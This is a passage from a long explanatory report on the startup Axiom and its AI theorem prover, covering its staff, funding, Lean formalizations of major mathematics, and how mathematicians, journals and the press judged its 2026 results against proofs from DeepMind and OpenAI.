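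Sengupta had spent eight years at Meta's AI research lab. According to B Capital's *Why We Invested*, Sengupta led the teams behind CrypTen and OpenGo, a program that plays Go, and had earlier worked on the training systems at Google Brain. François Charton, who also came from Meta, helped show in 2019 that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could learn symbolic integration. This was one of the first uses of transformers in mathematics. Thought Economics also lists Aram Markosyan, who led safety and fairness research at Meta's lab, and Hugh Leather, an early user of deep learning to generate code.

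The Standard reports that Hong hired Ken Ono, whose title is "founding mathematician", in December 2025 as the company's 15th employee, two months after it announced its first funding. Some accounts call him a cofounder, but he joined too late for that. By March 2026, Axiom had more than 30 employees.

### Ono's move from Virginia

Ono had mentored Hong when she was a student. In May 2025, he went to a meeting in Berkeley where mathematicians wrote hard problems to test AI models. He arrived sceptical and found that OpenAI's o4-mini identified the right papers in fields he knew well, even when its answer was wrong. He told Physics Today that he was depressed for the next two months, because a model seemed able to do much of what he had spent 30 years learning to do. He then decided that the work AI could take over was the routine part, considered several offers in Silicon Valley and chose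 Axiom.

He had another reason too. According to SwimSwam's *Renowned Professor Ken Ono Taking Leave From Virginia*, which summarizes an interview he gave to the Wall Street Journal, he was worried about the future of federal research funding. (A swimming website covered the move because Ono has advised Virginia's swimmers on technique.)

Sources disagree about whether Ono left the University of Virginia. Menlo Ventures, Axiom's main investor, wrote in its March 2026 announcement, *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works*, that he "resigned a tenured professorship". But VnExpress' *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono* quotes a Facebook post in which he wrote that he and his wife were "taking leave from UVA" and that this wasn't a goodbye. Physics Today also described him as on leave in April 2026, and he planned to keep supervising his Virginia students remotely. So he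 was on leave, at least until then. He said his salary at Axiom was similar to his old one.

### Funding

In June 2025, before Axiom had a product, The Information reported that Hong was in talks to raise $50 million at a valuation of $300 million to $500 million. On 2 October, Axiom announced a $64 million seed round at a valuation of $300 million. B Capital led the round, and Greycroft, Madrona and Menlo Ventures took part.

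Menlo Ventures led the next round, of $200 million, on 12 March 2026. It valued Axiom at $1.6 billion, including the new money, which was more than five times the valuation a little over five months earlier. Menlo's Matt Kraning joined the board. The research firm Sacra had described the round as smaller, at more than $100 million and a $1.5 billion valuation, and dated it to February. If that date is right, Axiom was closing the round at about the time it released the four results.

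None of the four February questions was 20 years old, although Menlo Ventures credits the prover with solving a 20-year-old number theory conjecture that Ono himself couldn't solve. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) repeats this claim and adds that the conjecture involves elements of calculus used to measure distances along curved surfaces. That sounds like the Chen–Gendron conjecture, which is about differentials and was published in 2021. The 20-year figure may refer to the wider problem of classifying strata, whose basic case Kontsevich and Zorich solved in 2003.

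### How Axiom means to earn money

In mid-2025, Hong told potential investors that Axiom's customers would be hedge funds and quantitative traders who need fast answers to hard mathematical problems. By the March 2026 funding round, the company instead planned to sell first to customers who need software checked, especially code written by AI.

A formally verified program comes with a proof that it has a stated property for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Companies have rarely used formal verification because it needs specialists and, by Menlo Ventures' estimate, 20 lines of proof for every line of code. If a prover such as AxiomProver could write those proofs cheaply, far more software would be worth verifying. Menlo Ventures expects the market to extend to all AI-written code that matters.

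Its announcement also claims that such a system "cannot hallucinate", which goes too far. Suppose you want to verify a program that sorts a list, and you require only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, so you would also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This is the same problem as checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim, and it is probably worse for commercial software, where nobody may have written down exactly what the program should do.

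Hong also sees an opportunity in chip design, where she estimates that verification takes three to four times as long as design. The number of states a circuit can be in can overwhelm automatic checkers. A single 64-bit counter has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so engineers often shrink the counter by hand before running the checker. A proof in Lean can avoid this by using induction to cover every value at once. Hong told Madrona that Axiom's prover had verified a part of a circuit that was too large for the usual tools, though far smaller than a whole chip. The proof took hundreds of lines of Lean, fewer than most of the system's competition proofs. If that is typical, the commercial problems may be easier than the mathematical ones.

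Another possible business, proposed by an analyst, is training other companies' models. Axiom already uses Lean's checks to train its own models, and Sacra's *Axiom as Training Truth Oracle* suggests that leading AI labs could use the prover in the same way.

Axiom has shown little sign of revenue so far, and Sacra wrote in early 2026 that it had none. Menlo Ventures names no customers and says the new money will go partly towards bringing "initial products to market", while Hong spoke to Madrona only of "potential customers" in the chip industry. AXLE has users around the world, including some who check blockchain software with it, but it is free. The $1.6 billion valuation is therefore based on what investors expect the technology to do, and the February results were part of the case for it.

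### Whole libraries in Lean

Hong's design for an AI mathematician includes a prover that finds proofs, a conjecturer that proposes new questions, and a knowledge base for looking up what mathematicians already know. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into Lean, connects them. The February results mainly tested the prover. A good knowledge base might have found Mirsky's 1947 article.

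In March 2026, Axiom released Axplorer, a tool that searches mathematical data for patterns that could lead to conjectures. Axiom's largest projects since then have been in autoformalization.

#### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as a whole number factors into primes. The cube's rotations break down into one simple group with three elements and three simple groups with two elements each, and 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

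The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In late October 2026, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete version in Lean. Over 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by engineers and mathematicians had produced about 43.1 million lines of code, around 12,000 times the length of the February proof about primes.

The agents were translating a proof that people had already found, and the work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, besides many misprints and missing assumptions. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which shows how the internal structure of a subgroup can determine the family of the whole group. Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to a claim in the published proof they were following. Other proofs of the theorem are sound, so the classification was never in doubt, but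 the company's mathematicians worked out a new argument based on a 1976 paper by Ronald Solomon.

The project also produced a formal statement that is much harder to read. A person who knows a little Lean can check the statement of the Chen–Gendron identity in a few minutes. To check the statement of the classification, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

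According to the post, the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, because if the definition of the Monster described some other group by mistake, the list would be missing a simple group, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. The argument is weaker for mistakes that only make the list too long. If the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, an extra entry doesn't invalidate the proof.

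#### The Stacks Project and other libraries

Johan de Jong of Columbia University started the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, in 2005. It has about 7,500 pages. On 4 November, Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a Lean version of all of it, with about 16 million lines. Unlike the classification, which exists to prove one theorem, this is a library whose definitions and results other people can import into their own proofs.

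In February, Mathlib's coverage limited which problems AxiomProver could attempt. A prover that can draw on thousands of theorems about curves and related objects is less restricted.

It followed this in November with Lean versions of several other landmarks, listed in Axiom Math's *Notes from the frontier*. They include the Weil conjectures, Faltings' theorem on rational points on curves, and the Minimal Model Program, a large part of modern geometry whose formalization took 2.1 million lines. AxiomProver also used the classification to formalize 30 published theorems that depend on it.

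### Number theory from spring to December 2026

AxiomProver also continued to prove theorems like those from February. Hong told Madrona about a result on Ramanujan's tau function, τ. If the *abc* conjecture is true, almost all primes are missing from the values of τ. Unlike the theorem about partially regular primes, this result depends on an unproved assumption.

By October the problems were much more ambitious, and several concerned the Riemann hypothesis and its relatives. The Riemann zeta function ζ(s), which is part of Euler's formula for the Bernoulli numbers, is also defined for complex s. The hypothesis says that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. Because the zeros are symmetric, it is enough to show that none has a real part above 1/2. For more than a century, nobody could exclude zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

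A number field is what you get by adding roots of a polynomial, such as √2, to the fractions. Each number field has its own Dedekind zeta function, in which ideals take the place of whole numbers. In *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026), Dean Cureton and Jesse Thorner showed that for every number field, this function has no zeros with a real part above 1 − 1/6000. They followed the strategy of recent work on Artin's primitive root conjecture, which had covered certain cyclotomic fields. A later version widened the zero-free band from 1/6000 to 1/32. Progress over the autumn was fast:

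| Result | No zeros with real part above | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Work on Artin's conjecture | 1 − 10⁻⁶ | Certain cyclotomic fields |
| Cureton and Thorner, 12 October | 1 − 1/6000 | Every number field |
| Cureton and Thorner, later version | 1 − 1/32 | Every number field |
| Levent Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | 1/2 | The Riemann zeta function |
| Axiom, 29 November | 1/2 | Totally real and CM fields |

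According to Axiom Math, another mathematician, Manjul Bhargava, used the October theorem the next day to show that every whole number except −1 and the perfect squares is a primitive root for a positive proportion of primes. A whole number is a primitive root of a prime p if its powers leave every nonzero remainder on division by p. For example, 2 is a primitive root of 5, because its powers leave remainders 2, 4, 3 and 1, but not of 7, where they leave only 2, 4 and 1. None of the February results had such an immediate use in number theory.

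Sources disagree about who found the proof. Cureton and Thorner state that AxiomProver generated the proofs and the Lean code. In its summary, Axiom Math credits its mathematicians with the proof and AxiomProver only with formalizing and verifying it. Cureton and Thorner's paper is the better source because its contributors were describing their own work. They also report that, compared with the work on Artin's conjecture, the hardest part was formalizing older results by Kazhdan and Patterson so that the argument would apply to all number fields.

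Another October paper gives an approximate form of a classical criterion for the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions. The hypothesis is true exactly when all the roots of every nonzero polynomial in a certain family are real and either negative or zero. Axiom Math proved that the proportion of roots that are real and negative tends to 100 percent as the degree grows. This does not prove the hypothesis, because some roots could still be exceptions.

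On 20 November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement and the proof were correct. On 29 November, Axiom extended the method in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026). A number field is totally real if it is generated by a number whose minimal polynomial has only real roots. Adding √2 to the fractions gives such a field, but adding the cube root of 2 doesn't, because the other two cube roots are complex. The theorem also covers CM fields, which include Kummer's cyclotomic fields.

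The proof bounds one determinant from above and from below. The main terms of the two bounds agree, which leaves an estimate for a sum over primes. A theorem of Landau then rules out the zeros. The proof also uses Cureton and Thorner's band of width 1/32, so the October theorem was a step towards a much stronger one.

Lean has checked how the result follows from three published theorems, but not the theorems themselves. Several of Axiom's September papers likewise rely on published theorems that Lean has not checked. In the Chen–Gendron project, Lean also checked one part of a longer argument, but the part checked here includes the new idea. 凤凰网 reports that Axiom has promised a version without the extra assumptions. On the same day, the company announced a new proof of a generalized form of the Ramanujan–Petersson conjecture. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture's best-known case, that |τ(p)|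 is at most 2p^(11/2), in the 1970s.

Named mathematicians wrote the February papers without AI, but Axiom Math is the only listed contributor to the November paper. Hexagon, the website that hosts it, labels the text a mix of human and AI writing and gives the level of human understanding as "some parts".

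## How did mathematicians, journals and the press judge the results?

The mathematicians who commented publicly mostly found the proof of Fel's conjecture interesting but thought Axiom had oversold it. Their fullest discussion is in the forum thread that Nguyễn started on 7 February. Nine people posted there over about ten hours, none of whom had written any of Axiom's four papers. Press reports were more enthusiastic, and by late June a journal had accepted at least one of the papers.

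### Did anyone but Fel work on Fel's conjecture?

Thomas Browning, who contributes to Mathlib, called the announcement "slightly overhyped". He didn't know who Fel was, so he searched Google Scholar for the paper containing the conjecture and found six citations. Five were in papers Fel had written alone, and the sixth was Axiom's. Browning thought it interesting that AI was starting to tackle published conjectures, but said that "to call it a big deal is still a bit of a stretch".

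Nguyễn asked whether Fel's conjecture was much harder than the competition problems and the questions posed by Paul Erdős that AI had already solved. The mathematician Timothy Chow replied that it is usually very hard to judge a problem's difficulty until many people have tried it, and that it wasn't clear anyone except Fel had tried this one. He also warned against what he called the egg of Columbus effect, in which a solution seems obvious once someone has shown it. Chow expected some people to call the conjecture easy because its proof is short, but he didn't think a short proof meant the problem was easy. In his view, there wasn't enough evidence to say whether it was easy or hard.

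At least two mathematicians besides Fel knew of the conjecture, since Amdeberhan and Ono had restated it in their 2025 paper with him. This is little evidence of independent interest, because Ono then joined Axiom and helped write the paper with the proof. Browning seems to have been right that the audience was small.

If anyone inferred from the length of the proof that the problem was easy, Kevin Buzzard would challenge them to prove it without looking at the solution, since the statement is easy to understand. It's a good challenge, but a fair version would include the definitions AxiomProver received, which may have contained the product formula that much of the proof relies on.

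In Axiom's favor, Chow also suggested that the proof of Fel's conjecture might have needed a wider and deeper range of known mathematics than the Erdős problems did, which would suggest that AI provers had improved. He contrasted MacGyver, the television hero who improvises with whatever is lying around, with the Borg, the *Star Trek* aliens who absorb everything they meet, and took Axiom to be claiming the Borg's kind of strength. Chow said he didn't know whether this was true of the proof. The Lean file draws on very little specialized mathematics, which suggests that AxiomProver's work was closer to MacGyver's.

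### The argument over "theory-building"

Axiom had presented its result on Fel's conjecture as "theory-building" mathematics, and Bryan Wang asked what that meant. Chow traced the term to an essay by Timothy Gowers, who divides mathematicians into problem solvers and theory builders. Chow guessed that Axiom wanted to set the conjecture apart from the Erdős problems, which people tend to regard as pure problem solving.

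Chow saw no sharp line between the two. He thought an AI would clearly be building theory if it invented a concept that changed the foundations of a subject, as Alexander Grothendieck did for algebraic geometry with schemes. He thought Axiom's wording suggested that a conjecture's subject code decided the matter. Axiom argued similarly in its 5 February post, justifying the description "mathematically central" by naming the fields the conjecture relates to. A better test of centrality is whether other people's results depend on the conjecture, and Browning's search had found none that did.

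Wang quoted a passage in which Gowers discusses the geometer Michael Atiyah. According to the passage, there is too much mathematics for anyone to remember, so the results that last are those people can organize coherently and explain economically. Fel's formula does well by that standard because one line replaces an endless series of separate calculations, but it was devised by Fel, not AxiomProver.

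Adam Topaz gave the harshest verdict and then the warmest because he first tested the wrong repository. He reduced the Lean code's imports to a handful of basic files and wrote that it was "very very very far" from theory building. He realized his mistake an hour and a half later. The files he had tested were almost certainly those for the Chen–Gendron identity, since they needed only remainders, ranges of whole numbers and a few routine proof tools. His first impression is therefore a fair independent description of that identity, which is the elementary part of the Chen–Gendron proof.

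Topaz then found the right files and noted that the proof of Fel's conjecture was less elementary, because it uses Bernoulli numbers. In his last message, he admitted that the proof was "pretty impressive" for an AI. He didn't explain why or withdraw his objection to "theory building", which Buzzard shared.

Apart from this accident, commenters in the thread hardly discussed the other three results. The Chen–Gendron conjecture arguably deserved more attention, because several theorems in a published paper depended on it.

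### The people who had asked the questions

Of the people who posed the questions, only Dawei Chen has judged the answer in print, and he did so as an author of the paper. In the July revision, Chen and colleagues write that nobody had noticed the link between the conjecture and Jacobi symbols. Chen is well placed to know, because he had worked on the problem with Gendron and discussed it with a colleague. He and his four co-authors at Axiom also benefit from the result. But Chen had failed to prove his own conjecture, so he has good reason to be impressed by a proof, even a short one.

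Fel discussed the work with Axiom's researchers. Neither he nor Gendron seems to have given a public opinion.

The closest thing to an outside judgment of the theorem on primes is the list of specialists whom Chen and colleagues thank for comments, but those comments are private. Kannan Soundararajan's message about dead ends was the most consequential judgment of the four results by an outside number theorist, because it ended the claim that the fourth was new.

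Axiom Math responded to Soundararajan openly in a note at the front of the paper. The researchers explain that they "mistakenly assumed" that the 2024 paper by Miller and colleagues described the status of the question accurately. They add that that paper doesn't mention Mirsky and that the Lean proof still stands. The explanation is honest but a little weak, because Miller and colleagues had only estimated the density with a random model while studying a different question. The lack of a reference to Mirsky was therefore poor evidence that nobody had worked out the true value.

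Axiom doesn't appear to have answered Browning or Chow directly.

### Press wording and the papers

Two days after the forum discussion, eWeek ran Harvey's *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack* (2026), an article from a sister newsletter. The headline gets the company's name wrong, and nothing in the papers supports its claim that no human could solve the problem. No human had proved the conjecture, but showing that none could would require a record of people trying and failing. Fel had struggled to calculate further cases, but he was only one person using his own method.

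Harvey's account of the run is better. He lists the three input files correctly and identifies the main idea, exponential generating functions. He says they turn discrete patterns into "smoother continuous functions", like melting LEGO bricks into Play-Doh, but the proof doesn't need anything continuous. Chen and colleagues call it a formal power series argument, which means that it treats the series as lists of coefficients, so it doesn't matter whether they converge.

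The article ends by mentioning materials science, drug discovery and medical devices that AI can guarantee won't malfunction. Nothing in the proof of Fel's conjecture is relevant to these. Axiom had claimed far less in its scope note four days earlier.

Axiom Math made bolder claims elsewhere. In the subtitle of the same post, it advertised a proof of a conjecture "linking syzygies to Ramanujan's identities", although Chen and colleagues state that their proof doesn't use the Ramanujan material. In its post on primes, the company wrote that AxiomProver had shown it can "think" like an analytic number theorist. It also called the result a synthesis of three great ideas, although AxiomProver was not asked to prove two of them.

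Axiom Math's later post *Infinitely Rare*, on prime values of Ramanujan's tau function, is more careful. It has a section on what AxiomProver "actually did", warns that "almost no primes" doesn't mean "finitely many", and predicts that tau will keep taking prime values forever, though very rarely.

Specialist journalism gave the February results little attention. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, a long article from the spring, mentions Axiom only as a place where mathematicians now work. The mathematicians quoted there were discussing AI in general, but some of their remarks fit this case:

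- Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said current models are very good at going through long lists of problems for easy ones. He described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Axiom hasn't published its failures, so outsiders can't tell how well this describes its work.
- Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that AI is changing how people do mathematics even by solving easy problems. On this view, Browning and Buzzard can both be right.
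- Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study worried that mathematicians could lose direct experience of understanding. Axiom's practice of having people write the papers goes some way to meet this, since the writers had to work out what the Lean files were doing.
- Igor Pak, also at UCLA, called ChatGPT "fantastic" at finding the right references. If so, a literature search with a chatbot might have turned up Mirsky's article before the paper on dead ends came out.

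### Which papers did journals accept?

In late May, Axios reported that five "leading journals" had accepted papers with AxiomProver proofs and that Axiom had eight papers out as preprints. Axios also wrote that the proofs had been "published", but the details it gave were about acceptances, which usually come months before publication. The information came from Axiom, and the article quotes no outside mathematician.

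Axios didn't name the eight papers, but it is possible to narrow them down. AxiomProver had contributed to at least eight by then: the four from February, *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026), *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026), the paper by Huang, and the May paper on partition polynomials.

| Paper | Month | Main field | Evidence of a journal |
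|---|---|---|---|
| k-differentials | February | Algebraic geometry, number theory | July revision thanks a referee |
| Fel's conjecture | February | Combinatorics, commutative algebra | *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, volume 224 |
| Primes | February | Number theory | "Journal" link on Axiom's post |
| Dead ends | February | Number theory | Axiom did not submit it |
| Tau function | March | Number theory | "Journal" link on Axiom's post |
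| Chebyshev quotients | April | Representation theory, combinatorics | None found |
| Huang's theorem | April | Combinatorics | None found |
| Partition polynomials | May | Combinatorics, number theory | None found |

The paper on dead ends is ruled out, and the one on partition polynomials was only a week old when Axios reported, which leaves six candidates for the five accepted papers. The news aggregator Backlist, in *AxiomProver-generated math papers accepted by peer-reviewed journals*, gives the fields as algebraic geometry, representation theory, number theory and combinatorics. If that is right, the k-differentials paper is probably the one in algebraic geometry, and the paper on Chebyshev quotients is probably the one in representation theory. The papers on Fel's conjecture, on primes and on the tau function would be the other three.

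Journals had probably accepted three of the four February papers by late May. The journal is confirmed only for the paper on Fel's conjecture. The "Journal" links are undated. The k-differentials paper may still have been under review in July.

Backlist calls the journals "solid", which seems more accurate than "leading", at least for the one journal named. The *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A* is a respected specialist journal, not one of the few that publish the most important results from all of mathematics. Its editors found the theorem worth publishing. That is compatible with Browning's view, since journals publish thousands of theorems a year that nobody would call a big deal.

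The preprint on Fel's conjecture has 21 authors, but Ono's list of publications names only five for the journal version, Chen and four colleagues. The preprint marks these five as mathematical contributors. The engineers and the two principal investigators are not listed.

Axios describes the accepted papers as containing "proofs created by its algorithms". That description fits some of the papers better than others, so the number of journal acceptances overstates the number of discoveries by AxiomProver. For the tau function, Axiom Math gave the system statements of the main theorem and the key lemmas, along with source files from the literature, so people had already outlined the proof. Huang's draft contained the whole proof. In the paper on Chebyshev quotients, an appendix separates "the human-written mathematics" from the AI's formalizations.

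### What is left for a referee

When a person writes a proof, the referee's most tedious job is to check every step. If Lean has checked the steps, the referee can spend that time on other work, but someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. Chen and colleagues print and explain their formal statement in the July revision so that readers can make the comparison.

A referee also has to check a proof's assumptions. The Lean proof about the tau function assumes the *abc* conjecture and a published result by the mathematician Xiong. Roughly, the *abc* conjecture says that if a + b = c and the three numbers have no common factor, then c can't be much larger than the product of the different primes that divide them. If someone wrote this in Lean as "c is never larger than that product", 1 + 8 = 9 would refute it, because the only primes involved are 2 and 3, and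 their product is 6. Lean would then accept a proof of anything from that false assumption, including the theorem about tau. The referee therefore has to check that AxiomProver stated the conjecture correctly in Lean, and also decide whether Xiong's result is correct.

Some steps were never formalized in Lean. For the k-differentials paper, a referee has to check the Jacobi-symbol argument and the geometry. The July abstract stresses that Lean checked the identity "and not the geometric results", perhaps at the referee's request. The appendix still misleadingly describes the identity as equivalent to the number-theoretic content of the conjecture, although the identity is weaker.

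Referees also check how a paper describes earlier work. The preprint on primes attributes the proof of the Lichtenbaum–Quillen conjectures, which concern K-groups, to "the work of Borel and others". Armand Borel calculated the ranks of these groups, but the proof of the conjectures depends on much later work by Vladimir Voevodsky and Markus Rost. This doesn't affect the theorem on primes, but a reader who trusted the sentence would credit the wrong person. Whether a result is new is a larger question about earlier work, and it took a specialist to answer it for the result on dead ends.

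Lean does not check the written proof. The revised preprint on Fel's conjecture still has a wrong sign in a definition. This is only a misprint, because the later steps use the correct sign and Lean has checked the result separately, but in an ordinary paper such an error might make a referee doubt the theorem.

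## How do the four results compare with other AI proofs of early 2026?

Between January and March 2026, mathematicians also obtained new proofs with AI systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the startup Harmonic. The closest comparisons with Axiom's results are solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős and to First Proof, a set of ten research questions whose authors had kept their own answers secret. Axiom's proofs came with more thorough computer checks than most of the others, but First Proof is better evidence that AI could answer questions specialists find hard.

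### Erdős problem 728

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected Erdős's problems on a website since 2023. In January 2026 the site listed 1,179 problems, 41 percent of them with solutions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) points out that "open" on this site means only that somebody qualified has looked for a published solution and not found one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of the "open" problems. Scientific American reported that AI tools had since helped mark about 100 problems as solved, mostly through literature searches.

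Problem 728, from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, needed a new proof. The problem is to find how far a + b can exceed n if a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For example, 7! · 5! divides 10! · 2!, and 7 + 5 exceeds 10 by 2. The new theorem is that the excess can be close to any chosen multiple of ln n, for infinitely many n, even when a and b are both well below n.

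Kevin Barreto announced a first proof on 4 January. He had given an argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs. Users of the site decided that the proof answered only one reading of a vaguely worded problem. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to the reading they preferred. The model extended it, and Aristotle finished the Lean proof on 6 January. With ChatGPT's help, Sothanaphan then translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

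The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the excess is k. The condition is then that the binomial coefficient (m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m). For k = 2, this holds when m = 5, because 21 divides 252, but fails when m = 4, because 15 doesn't divide 70.

Kummer's theorem explains the failure. The number of times a prime p divides (2m choose m) is the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. In base 3, for example, 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carry. So the proof needs an m that produces many carries in every small prime base, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. Primes above 2k are never an obstacle. For each smaller prime, only a tiny share of the numbers between M and 2M fail, since at least a third of a typical number's digits are large enough to force a carry. When M is large,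 the numbers that fail for any of these primes don't fill the range, so some m works.

This proof resembles AxiomProver's proof about dead ends, which also counts the remainders a number has to avoid. Carl Pomerance had used carries in 2015 much as this proof does. When forum users asked him about the new proof, he replied that a modification of his own argument should give a similar result, and he soon wrote it up with a slightly stronger conclusion. But KoishiChan, a user who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, found none for this one.

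Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on the first attempt. Variations of the argument also solved problems 729 and 401 within a week.

### DeepMind's 700 attempts

In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. They published its failures along with its successes. Aletheia is built on the model Gemini Deep Think and works in ordinary language. One component writes a solution and another checks it for flaws. The system then accepts the solution, revises it or starts again.

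| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| New solutions, complete or partial | 5 |

Most of the technically correct answers were useless because they relied on readings of the problems that Erdős didn't intend. Of the 13 useful ones, eight had precedents. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled problem 1089, and problem 397 was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues had counted as many as nine new solutions before further searches and outside experts reduced the number to five. Feng and colleagues found searching for precedents harder than checking the proofs.

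They don't think any of the five would make a research paper on its own. The best one solves problem 1051, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. The solution proves that if whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on grow fast enough, the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … is irrational. Aletheia and several mathematicians later generalized it in a separate paper.

Five new solutions from 700 attempts is a success rate of 0.7 percent. Axiom has published no comparable figure for its four results.

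### First Proof

On 5 February, the day Axiom announced its proof of Fel's conjecture, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research. The 11 organizers had a proof of about five pages or less for each question and kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February. AI systems therefore could not find the official solutions online, but everyone knew that the questions had answers, which is not guaranteed for open conjectures.

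The organizers tried the questions on the best public models, giving each model one attempt per prompt, but they didn't grade other people's entries. The table combines their comments with OpenAI's assessment of its own attempts and the verdicts DeepMind collected from experts:

| Question | Subject | Public models | OpenAI's internal model | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stochastic analysis | Not solved | Not settled | No answer |
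| 2 | Representation theory | Not solved | Wrong | Correct |
| 3 | Algebraic combinatorics | Not solved | Not settled | No answer |
| 4 | Roots of polynomials | Not solved | Probably correct | No answer |
| 5 | Algebraic topology | Incomplete | Probably correct | Correct |
| 6 | Spectral graph theory | Not solved | Probably correct | No answer |
| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Not solved | Not settled | Correct |
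| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Incomplete | Not settled | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Tensor analysis | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |
| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |

If these verdicts are right, the two companies' systems together solved eight of the ten.

Question 4, from Nikhil Srivastava, is about a way of combining two polynomials whose roots are all real. Take one matrix for each polynomial, with the polynomial's roots as its eigenvalues. Rotate one matrix, add it to the other, and find the characteristic polynomial of the result. The combination is the average of this polynomial over all rotations. Srivastava asked whether a certain measure of how far apart the roots are is always at least as large for the combination as the sum of the measures for the two originals. For quadratics, the measure is half the squared gap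 between the roots. Combining x² − 1 and x² − 4 gives x² − 5, and the combination's measure of 10 equals the sum of the originals' measures, 2 and 8. The hard part is proving the inequality for every degree. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro tried a strategy that Srivastava said could not succeed, while OpenAI's internal model probably proved the inequality.

Question 7 had the best evidence of difficulty, because Shmuel Weinberger had listed it as an open problem in a 2023 book before he and two colleagues solved it. It asks whether a group of a certain type that contains an element of order 2 can be the fundamental group of a compact manifold whose universal cover has the same rational homology as a point.

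One version of Aletheia gave a flawed proof that it can't. It argued that the cover has Euler characteristic 1, like a point, and that the element of order 2 pairs up the cover's points. Gluing each pair together would then halve the Euler characteristic to 1/2, which is impossible because an Euler characteristic must be a whole number. But the halving rule, which holds for finite shapes, can fail for infinite ones like the cover. Weinberger gives an infinite shape whose Euler characteristic is 1 both before and after the gluing. Another version of Aletheia found a different proof, which all three experts consulted accepted.

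#### How much people helped

According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its staff sometimes suggested during the runs that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some questions. The model was still in training and became able to solve more of the questions as the week went on. OpenAI admits the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

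DeepMind's rules were stricter. Feng, Jung and colleagues (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, 2026) copied the questions into the system unchanged and did not intervene while it generated answers. But they ran two versions of the system and chose the better answer to each question. One version got four of the six right and the other got five, counting the disputed answer, so the score of six depends partly on experts being able to tell good proofs from bad.

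This is close to what Axiom means by "autonomous", but Feng and colleagues published the prompts, the raw outputs and a comparison of how much computing each answer used. Every First Proof answer took more computing than the one for Erdős problem 1051, and question 7 took far more than the rest.

### DeepMind's other results

*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 11 February 2026) summarized DeepMind's recent work and ranked the mathematical results from Level 0 to Level 4. Level 2 means "publishable quality", Level 3 a major advance and Level 4 a landmark. The ranking included four autonomous Erdős solutions, leaving out a partial answer to problem 935. Three were at Level 0, and the solution to problem 1051 was at Level 1. The highest-ranked result with no human intervention was a Level 2 paper that calculates eigenweights, which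 are certain constants in arithmetic geometry. DeepMind claimed no results at Level 3 or 4.

On this scale, Axiom's proof of Fel's conjecture would probably be Level 2, since a specialist journal published it. The theorem on primes and the Chen–Gendron proof could plausibly be Level 2 too, though people did more of the work on the latter. The result on dead ends would be at the bottom because it wasn't new.

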